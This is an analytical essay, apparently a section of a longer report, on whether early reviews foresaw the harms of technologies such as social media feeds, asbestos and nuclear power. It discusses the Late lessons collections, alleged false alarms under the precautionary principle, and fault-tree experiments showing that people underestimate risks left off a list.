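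A review organised around content and contacts would tend to miss the effects of ranking, because the reviewers ask whether a particular picture is suitable or a particular stranger is dangerous. One video about dieting is harmless to most girls, and it would pass. If a girl pauses over the first few and is sent two hundred in a week, together they could harm her, although each is still lawful and suitable. Ranking also changes what people write, because they learn which posts are ranked highly. Byron thought the internet had "no obvious single point at which editorial control can be exercised". That was a fair description of the web in early 2008, but a ranked feed has such a point, and the company controls it.

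Most of the systems that social media sites use to choose what people see came after the early child-safety reviews. Facebook had a simple form of selection from September 2006, when it launched its News Feed. It added the Like button in February 2009, and later that year it began showing users by default the posts its software ranked as most interesting. YouTube started to favour videos that kept people watching in 2012. Twitter and Instagram moved away from newest-first order in 2016, and TikTok, which fills its main feed largely with posts by strangers, spread outside China soon afterwards. Reviewers in 2008 could have asked how sites chose what to display, but there was little for them to measure yet.

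In experiments lasting up to three months, changing how social media feeds rank posts affected what people saw and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their politics. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave about 23,000 Facebook users a newest-first feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the site and saw fewer uncivil posts, but they saw more political and untrustworthy material, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. In 2024 another team reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. Showing people more or fewer hostile partisan posts changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. No such experiment has lasted ten years.

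### Incitement in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before, nationalist monks and politicians, along with soldiers posing as ordinary users, had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which was the main way most people in the country used the internet.

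United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook acknowledged that year that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence there. According to Reuters, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese.

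The evidence therefore establishes that people used Facebook to incite hatred and violence in Myanmar and that the company failed to control it. It is harder to determine how much Facebook's ranking algorithms added, because nobody can test what would have happened with a different feed. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. But the army had its own reasons for the attack and did most of the killing, and it might have acted without any social network.

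Evidence from Germany comes closest to testing whether online hatred causes violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts increased on a far-right party's Facebook page, attacks on refugees increased most in places with many Facebook users. This connection largely disappeared during local internet outages. The findings make it more plausible that online hatred causes some violence, though scattered assaults in Germany differ greatly from a military campaign.

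This harm has caused more deaths than any other in the history of social media, and it fell outside the scope of both 2008 reviews. The British review was about British children, and Schrock and boyd described the American task force's scope as intentionally US-centric. Both reviews mentioned hateful content as something a young person might come across.

### Foreign influence campaigns

From about 2014, a company in St Petersburg called the Internet Research Agency paid staff to pose as Americans online and inflame political arguments. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million Americans between 2015 and 2017. American investigators from both parties accept that the campaign took place.

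The best evidence suggests that the Russian campaign didn't change many votes, at least on Twitter. In a study published in 2023, researchers compared the accounts that nearly 1,500 Americans followed in 2016 with the same people's answers to repeated surveys. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and most of those users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They could not study Facebook in the same way, and the survey would not have detected a small shift in a state with a very close result. The discovery of the campaign may itself have done harm by giving Americans a reason to distrust an election result, but that harm is difficult to measure.

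### The dispute over teenage mental health

In a US government survey, the share of high-school girls who reported feeling persistently sad or hopeless in the past year rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of this increase by taking time away from sleep and friends, and by exposing girls to constant comparison. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that the evidence shows mostly correlations, often small ones, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

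Two results from large surveys appear to contradict each other. Tes' *Third of 15-year-olds indulge in extreme internet use* reported British figures in which 12 per cent of children who spent no time on social networks on a school day had symptoms of mental ill health, compared with 27 per cent of those who spent three hours or more. But in 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being.

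The two results can be much closer than they look. If a tenth of children were heavy users and 27 per cent of them had symptoms, against 12 per cent of everyone else, heavy use would still explain less than 2 per cent of the variation, because most unhappy children would not be heavy users. Haidt and his colleagues also objected that "digital technology" included television and computer games, and that the association is stronger for girls on social media. Neither result shows what caused what, and the think tank that reported the British figures suggested that some children use the internet to cope with difficulties at school.

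Experiments can separate cause from effect, but the largest ones have studied adults. Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Study | What researchers compared | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and three other economists, 2018 | About 1,660 American adults, some paid to leave Facebook for four weeks | Improvement of 0.09 |
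| Allcott and a larger team, 2020 | About 19,900 Facebook users who left for six weeks or for one | Improvement of 0.06 |
| The same team, 2020 | About 15,600 Instagram users, same method | Improvement of 0.04 |
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, using data from the 2000s | American colleges before and after Facebook reached them | Worsening of about 0.09 |

These effects are small but fairly consistent, though they have serious limits as evidence about 13-year-old girls. Participants in the first three studies knew whether they had left the site, and people who expect to feel better may say that they do. They also chose to take part for money, so the studies excluded anyone who would not give up the site for the amount offered. A review of 27 smaller experiments, published by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson in 2024, found an average effect that could not be distinguished from zero. Haidt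 and a colleague dispute how the review combined short breaks with longer ones.

Such experiments might also underestimate the harm, because they remove one person at a time and cannot measure what happens when everyone leaves together. A teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay. In another study, American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but on average they would have paid $28 for everybody at their university, including themselves, to give it up together.

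The college study avoids this problem, because Facebook arrived for a whole campus at once. It also suggests that engagement ranking is not the only cause of harm, since Facebook reached most of these colleges in 2004 and 2005, before the News Feed or the Like button. The economists thought the most likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. If so, the harm may already have been present when the 2008 reviewers did their work, in a form that nobody had measured.

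The National Academies committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. That still seems reasonable for the population as a whole, but a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people. In 2022 a British coroner found that depression and the harmful effects of online material had both played a part in the death by self-harm of 14-year-old Molly Russell. The Molly Rose Foundation, which her family founded, records the finding in *Preventable Yet Pervasive* (2023). It also quotes a boy's comment under a post about suicide, "My FYP knows me better than my parents", which refers to TikTok's main feed.

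Byron had warned that self-harm and suicide sites were dangerous to vulnerable children who might find them. The newer complaint is that social media feeds show children such material without their looking for it. In *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), the foundation reported that it was still widespread on TikTok and Instagram. The foundation campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of test accounts and its definition of harmful material deserve some caution.

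### Court verdicts and age limits

American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the young woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles challenged the design of the services. A jury found in her favour in March 2026, one day after another jury reached a verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). New Mexico had sued in 2023, accusing the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. Both 2008 reviews had emphasised sexual exploitation but had barely considered harm from the design of the services.

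In June, before the companies appealed, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. The verdict also worries some people who dislike Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating. A common legal objection is that nobody would become addicted to scrolling endlessly through dull posts, so a claim about design is really a claim about speech. The appeal may settle whether the law accepts a distinction between design and speech, though it can't settle how many teenagers the sites have harmed.

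Governments have turned to age limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest services to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026, the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, because many children had several accounts.

That measures enforcement, but not how many children opened new accounts with a false age, or whether they slept better or felt less lonely. Experience with the older rule, a minimum age of 13 that most services set for themselves, is discouraging. In Ireland, a survey of more than 100 schools found that only 11 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 used no social media, according to *Social media use and age limits for children and adolescents* (2026), a paper from the NSRF, an Irish suicide-research foundation.

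The reviewers of 2008 had doubts about age checks too. Byron wrote that nobody should treat them as a "silver bullet". The American task force examined 40 safety technologies, including age verification, and advised the attorneys general not to endorse any of them, partly because almost all raised privacy or security problems. Since then, regulators have also begun to deal with ranking directly. Under guidelines for the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms should adjust their recommendation systems so that children encounter harmful content less often.

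### Who warned early, and why the reviews gave it little weight

Some of the later harms were clearly foreseeable. The psychologist Kimberly Young described internet addiction in 1996. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Republic.com* that people who filtered their own news would become more extreme. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), B. J. Fogg explained how designers could use computers to change what people do, and discussed the ethical dangers. By 2006 Pew had asked hundreds of experts about addiction and polarisation in its surveys.

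| Later harm | In the 2008 child-safety reviews | Warning in print by 2008 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Byron: little weight; task force summary: not listed | Yes | Established for some users; how many is contested |
| A general decline in teenage mental health | Not listed as an effect | Only in general terms | Contested |
| Polarisation by feeds | Outside their scope | Yes, though not about ranking | Contested |
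| Covert foreign campaigns | Outside their scope | Carr's warning about governments was general | Campaigns established; effect on votes doubtful |
| Incitement to mass violence | Outside their scope | None known about social networks | Incitement established; share of the blame contested |

Reviewers in 2008 could not reasonably have foreseen the harm in Myanmar, where fewer than one person in a hundred used the internet. Facebook could have foreseen it a few years later. Between 2013 and 2015, several people who knew the country, including the journalist Aela Callan and the technology entrepreneur David Madden, told company staff that users were spreading dangerous hatred. Madden compared Facebook's possible role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

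Respondents to the Pew survey in which Carr predicted mass manipulation included danah boyd, who helped direct the American task force and co-wrote its literature review. A lack of contact between experts is therefore a poor explanation, at least in this case, for why the warnings about compulsive use were left out.

The sponsors' questions explain more. The attorneys general already had particular dangers in mind, and the British government wanted advice on unsuitable material. The task force's rules of evidence narrowed the answer further, because Schrock and boyd gave priority to recent American surveys with representative samples. This was a sensible way to counter a panic about predators, but it also meant that a harm researchers had not yet measured was unlikely to be included, however many people had warned of it.

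The task force's most important finding was that a child's psychology and family predicted risk better than the use of any particular site. This may well be true of bullying and solicitation, but it gives reviewers who accept it another reason not to examine a site's design.

Two years after her 2008 review, Byron complained in *Do we have safer children in a digital world* that a focus on "the most terrible but least frequent risks" could distort the debate. The review had proposed a partial remedy, a permanent national council with a continuing research programme, which could have added new harms as they appeared. The government set up the council, but by 2018 only 13 of her 38 recommendations were fully in force, according to the NSPCC's *10 years since the Byron Review* (2018). It took a later parliamentary inquiry, *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health*, to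 examine age-appropriate design and a legal duty of care for the companies.

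## Studies that compare many technologies

Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and social media are only four technologies, and all of them are famous. Someone could probably pick four others to show that experts have blind spots, or that they don't. Larger comparisons might avoid this problem, depending on how researchers chose the cases.

### The European collections

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It contains 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene, radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. A second volume, published in 2013, added 20 more. Of these, nine covered health hazards such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke, six covered ecosystems, and five covered newer subjects such as mobile phones.

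The editors of the first volume chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had responded. They asked each author when the first "credible scientific 'early warning'" appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what people could learn from it. Slides on both volumes from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) use the looser phrase "first plausible early warning". Under a looser standard, the first warning comes earlier and the delay looks longer.

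Many of the authors had taken part in the events they wrote about. Joe Farman, who discovered the hole in the ozone layer, wrote the chapter on ozone, and Morris Greenberg, who helped set up the first register of an asbestos cancer, co-wrote the one on asbestos. They knew their subjects well, but some were judging disputes in which they had taken a side.

### Asbestos from 1898 to 1998

Commercial mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first British warning to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories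 were now taking more care over dust. Nobody checked the claim about the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government survey of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. By 1968 the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them.

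The evidence on cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one English factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, the cancer that later worried researchers studying carbon nanotubes. Forty-five of their 47 patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, when asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people there each year.

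The ban came 100 years after Deane's report, 68 years after the 1930 survey and 34 years after the agreement about mesothelioma. If the 1931 regulations count as the response to the survey, the delay after the survey was one year. Deane warned of lung damage, not cancer, so her report does not show that mesothelioma was foreseeable in 1898. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict dust control would have limited the cancers even before anyone knew about them.

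Part of the delay arose because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Factories became less dusty over that time, so manufacturers could always blame workers' illnesses on earlier, higher dust levels and say that present levels were safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

Asbestos researchers also concentrated on factories and overlooked insulation workers and others who used the finished product, who were often at greater risk. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later called this a "stupid mistake". A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims.

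Other hazards had very different delays. According to the summaries in the European Environment Agency's second volume, experts warned in 1925 that lead in American petrol would harm health, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Japan officially identified Minamata disease, which is mercury poisoning from contaminated fish, in 1956, and the factory responsible stopped using the process that caused it in 1968. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977, three years after Molina and Rowland published their prediction. Averaging these delays would mean little, because the final action is a complete ban in one case and a partial ban in another.

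### The twelve lessons

The agency drew twelve lessons from the 2001 cases, which Hansen and three co-authors later used to check nanotechnology policy. In brief, they advise governments to:

1. admit ignorance, as well as uncertainty and known risk
2. pay for long-term monitoring and for research into early warnings
3. look for blind spots and gaps in the science
4. remove barriers to learning between disciplines
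5. judge a technology under the conditions in which people really use it
6. examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks
7. compare alternatives, and favour technologies that are varied and easy to adapt
8. use the knowledge of lay people as well as specialists
9. take account of the values of different social groups
10. keep regulators independent of interested parties
11. remove institutional barriers to learning and action
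12. act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, without waiting for endless analysis

Only the advice about ignorance and blind spots deals mainly with harms that nobody has noticed. Most of the rest is about harms that somebody knows of but regulators have not heard about or acted on, because the editors looked for hazards with an early warning when choosing cases. Some of the histories still include harms that specialists had ruled out. For example, experts on Minamata disease at first missed the damage to unborn children because the medical consensus held that the mercury compound could not cross the placenta.

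### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume also wanted examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit examples but found none suitable. They also considered an American publication with about 25 examples, but the people who had recommended it did not take up an invitation to present the strongest half dozen.

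Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the 2013 volume. The precautionary principle holds that governments should sometimes act against a serious threat before they have strong proof of harm. Its critics fear that it leads to needless regulation, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 alleged examples.

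They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
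| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms concerned the safety of a technology or product. American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause it in people. Regulators were also slow to approve irradiating food to kill germs, a practice that later reviews found safe for consumers. In a third case, American officials expected a crop disease to be as destructive in 1971 as it had been the year before, so they encouraged farmers to plant extra maize.

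The fourth case, the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, was the most harmful. That January, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The expected epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

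Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. They concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

The strongest objections concern that classification. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) replied to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but thought the criteria were questionable and labelled "many highly uncertain risks" as real. The table of cases offers some support for this, because it lists monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American food regulators regard as safe, among the real risks.

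The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article published by Cambridge Network that this definition counts a scare as false only if regulators act on it. Its main example was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The group wrongly said that the chapter treated this question as unsettled, when the chapter listed the claim as an alarm that led to no regulation. But the objection is sound. Large studies found no link with autism, and the scare did harm even though regulators did not act on it, because some parents refused the vaccine for their children.

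The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition used. Four out of 88 cases is about 5 per cent. Counting only the cases with a clear answer, 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, gives about 13 per cent. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to about 35 per cent. That is too high, since one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

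None of these percentages shows how often regulators overreact. The 88 cases were accusations of overreaction, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, some of whom had also dismissed ozone depletion and global warming. The count is good evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable, but weak evidence about the thousands of regulations that nobody listed.

### Why known disasters cannot show how often warnings are right

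As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country introduces 1,000 technologies over several decades, and somebody publishes a warning about 400 of them. Fifty eventually do serious harm.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A study of disasters alone can't show governments how often warnings prove right. Suppose people gave 400 warnings about new technologies, and only 40, or 10 per cent, proved right. A historian who studied all 50 disasters that occurred would find that somebody had warned of 40 of them, or 80 per cent. The historian would miss the 360 mistaken warnings, because they concerned technologies that never caused disasters.

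If people had warned about only 10 of the harmless technologies instead of 360, then 80 per cent of the warnings (40 of 50) would have been right. But the historian would still write the same book, because the 50 disasters would be the same.

The European collections are even more selective than this historian. Their editors looked for harms that someone had warned about, so most of their cases belong with the 40 in the top left of the table. The collections can't be used to estimate what share of disasters anyone foresaw, because the editors weren't looking for cases like the 10 that surprised everybody. Adding a few false alarms from critics' books doesn't solve the problem, since no one knows what fraction of the foreseen harms or of the false alarms the researchers found.

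Warnings can still be useful even if most of them are wrong. In the table, a technology with a warning is six times as likely to do serious harm as one without. If each disaster costs $1 billion and a precaution that prevents it costs $10 million, acting on all 400 warnings would cost $4 billion and save $40 billion. At $200 million per precaution, acting on them all would cost $80 billion, twice what it would save. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who demand very strong evidence. Some scientists do demand this, but a person with no vested interest and a lower standard of evidence could also object if precautions were expensive and most warnings were wrong.

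Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed them as controversies rather than disasters, so they could be used to study how often warnings prove right. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, Mazur looked for features, visible at the outset, that separated true warnings from false ones. The clearest was a reputable scientific source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners.

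This result can be true even though a factory inspector was right about asbestos decades before most doctors. Lay people might be wrong more often than scientists and still be the first to notice some serious harms. Mazur's sample includes only warnings that became public controversies, so it leaves out harms that nobody warned about.

### Looking back at older technologies

Researchers can also avoid choosing only disasters by picking an ordinary technology and asking what people expected of it. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation paid for several "retrospective technology assessments" that did this. Congress had just created an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from 1974 to 1995, and historians hoped to learn how well anyone could assess a new technology. Few of the old technologies had received a formal assessment, so the historians mostly compared scattered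 forecasts, or the knowledge available at the time, with what happened.

One of these studies, led by the historian Joel Tarr, examined American sewers. Nineteenth-century cities built them to carry waste away from homes, and many engineers expected rivers to dilute and purify it. Planners judged the sewers by their effects on the city paying for them. The sewers made that city's streets and houses cleaner, but cities downstream drew their drinking water from the same rivers and suffered more typhoid.

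The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led the study of the telephone, published in 1983 as *Forecasting the Telephone*. Pool and his students collected predictions made between 1876 and 1940 and compared them with what happened. Some were remarkably good. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires could join homes, shops and factories through a central office. But a year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told Parliament that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys.

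Pool concluded that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of what customers would pay for. Preece had the technical knowledge but misjudged the market. The comparison slightly favours people like Bell, whose company could help make his forecast come true. Pool also found that the telephone both helped businesses crowd into skyscrapers and helped families and firms move to the suburbs. A forecaster who correctly predicted only one of these effects could still be wrong about how cities would change.

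These studies give some reason for optimism about predicting how people will use a technology. They are weaker evidence about predicting harms, because investors in a technology like the telephone had much more reason to ask whether it would sell than whom it might hurt.

### Parson's six kinds of risk

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares risks by how well societies have controlled them. He asks whether people knew enough about a risk to choose a response, and whether they had the power to carry it out. Collingridge thought people know too little to choose a response while a technology is young, and lack the power to carry one out once it is established. Parson finds three kinds of risk that largely escaped this dilemma and three that did not.

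| Kind of risk | Examples | What made control easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled fairly well** | | |
| New technology, familiar hazard | Pollution from cars | Scientists understand the chemistry, so regulators fall behind but catch up |
| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, airlines | Accidents are hard to predict, but there are few operators and nearly everyone wants strict safety |
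| Extreme dangers from research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Knowledge is very poor, but funders can stop the work |
| **Controlled less well** | | |
| Newly discovered ways of causing harm | Smog, ozone depletion | The product is already in wide use when scientists find the harm |
| Harm that depends on behaviour and politics | Smartphones, climate engineering | Millions of people decide how to use the technology, and limits may restrict their freedom |
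| Loosely defined capabilities | Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology | One name covers many activities, so rules cover too much or too little |

Another success involved two large particle colliders. Before they began operating, a few physicists thought that collisions between heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts reviewed the experiments and judged them safe, and no such process occurred when the colliders ran. As with recombinant DNA, Parson leaves open whether this was good management or luck.

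Changes in behaviour can offset part of a technical improvement. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. Climate engineering, meaning deliberate intervention to limit global warming, could similarly reduce the pressure leaders feel to cut emissions if they believe it offers a cheap remedy. The technology could therefore do harm before anyone uses it.

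Parson says the six kinds overlap and are not a strict classification. Some cases also fit badly. Climate change looks like a familiar hazard because scientists can measure the gases that cause it, but control has been slow, which Parson blames on interests that oppose regulation. Asbestos could also be measured, and its danger to the lungs was clear by 1930, but Britain took another 68 years to ban it. Knowing how a harm works seems to help regulators only when they are also willing to confront the people who profit from it.

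Nanotechnology partly supports Parson's scheme. Parson puts it among the loosely defined capabilities, but the British reviewers of 2004 separated self-replicating machines from inhaled particles. This left them with the particles, a risk that toxicologists already knew how to study.

Parson's scheme grades the control of technologies rather than foresight about their risks, so it is only indirect evidence of what experts missed. The scheme was also derived from past cases, so those cases can't properly test it. A fair test would sort new technologies into the six kinds in advance and then see which ones caused problems.

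### Patterns that depend less on the choice of cases

The most reliable pattern is that assessors consider only the people nearest to the technology, or those paying for it, and miss harm to others. Asbestos researchers studied factories and missed many of the users, while sewer builders protected one city but harmed the next. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than for most because it appears both in a collection of disasters and in a study that began with an ordinary technology.

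A material can also turn out to cause a second kind of harm after people have recognised the first. People knew that asbestos scarred lungs before they knew that it caused cancer. Parson gives the example of synthetic chemicals that Rachel Carson linked to ecological damage in the early 1960s. In the 1990s other scientists found that some of the same chemicals disrupted hormones at much lower concentrations. Both examples come from lists of known hazards, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

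Other conclusions depend heavily on the choice of cases. *Late lessons* collects cases in which action came late, so it was bound to contain long delays. Many companies in its histories hid or disputed evidence, but firms with harmless products have less to hide and rarely appear in such books. The European Environment Agency reasonably describes the project as an illustration of how damaging neglect of precaution can be. Showing that warnings usually prove right and that false alarms are rare would require a sample of warnings chosen without regard to the outcome.

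The comparisons also share many cases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Parson's article and the European volumes both cover ozone depletion and nuclear power, and acid rain appears in both Parson's article and the list of alleged false alarms.

The choice of past cases also affects what assessors expect from a new technology. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) recommend studying earlier innovations but warn against simply extrapolating from them. They imagine researchers developing artificial cells that could deliver drugs or clean up pollution. An assessor could compare the cells with medical implants and organ transplants, or with genetically modified organisms, which the public had received differently in medicine and in farming. An assessor who looked only at transplants might prepare for questions about patients but overlook the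 cells' effects on the environment, such as in rivers.

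## Experiments on noticing what a list of risks omits

Case histories can show that an assessment left out a harm, but rarely whether its readers could have noticed the gap. In an experiment, researchers can remove items from a list and measure how much people allow for the missing ones. The best-known experiment of this kind used a list of reasons a car might not start.

### The missing branches

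*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports a test of whether people notice gaps in a fault tree, the kind of diagram that reactor analysts use. A later chapter by the same psychologists, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the procedure and figures.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The researchers asked 93 students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to say how many each branch had caused. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The researchers warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

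Students with the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 failures in 100, ignition for 14.4, mischief for 5.1 and all other problems for 7.8. Without the first three branches, those failures belong under "all other problems", which should therefore rise to

19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8.

The students who saw the shorter tree put it at only 14.0. It should have grown sixfold but did not quite double. They attributed most of the missing failures to the causes they were shown, which raised the battery's share from 26.4 to 43.2.

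The researchers also tried a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and repeated the original test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shorter tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that people moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
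| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. But the mechanics did better than that suggests, allowing for about two-fifths of what was missing, while students given the same tree allowed for less than a fifth. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the same error among experienced hospitality managers who judged the causes of poor profits at a restaurant.

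In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This mistake is more serious for a risk assessment, because a list that leaves out some kinds of accident could make the whole technology look safer.

The researchers also found that when they split one branch of the tree into two, people judged the same set of problems to cause about 30 per cent more failures. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. Someone drawing up a list of risks could therefore make a hazard look larger by giving it two headings.

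### Why people allow too little for "all other"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily.
- **Ambiguity:** some causes could fit under more than one heading. A loose battery cable, for example, might count as a battery fault or a starting-system fault.
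- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included everything important.

The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted those causes. Availability and ambiguity both contributed to the error, but credibility did not. If ambiguity explains part of the result, the students overlooked less than the table suggests, because some of the failures they moved to the battery branch could reasonably belong there. The finding on credibility may not extend to official assessments, because a cover story in a laboratory carries much less authority than a government report that took 60 people three years.

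Another possible cause is that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little, as *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* argues. This fits the effect of splitting a branch. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the general effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

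An even split between categories can't fully explain the result for the missing branches, though. The shorter tree had four categories, so an even split would have given "all other problems" 25 per cent. Students who started there and adjusted part of the way towards 46.8 per cent would have answered between those two figures, but the first group gave only 14 per cent.

If people forget causes because they can't see them, an obvious remedy is to have them write down more causes before they estimate anything. This helps, but the underestimate it has to correct is large. Even doubling the share that the first group of students gave to "all other problems" would have raised it only to 28 per cent.

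### Ranges that are too narrow

People also tend to be too sure of the estimates they do make. In a common test, researchers ask people for a range that has a 98 per cent chance of containing some unknown quantity. If people judged their uncertainty well, the true value would fall outside about 2 per cent of these ranges. According to Slovic and colleagues, experiments with many kinds of people found that it fell outside 20 to 50 per cent of them.

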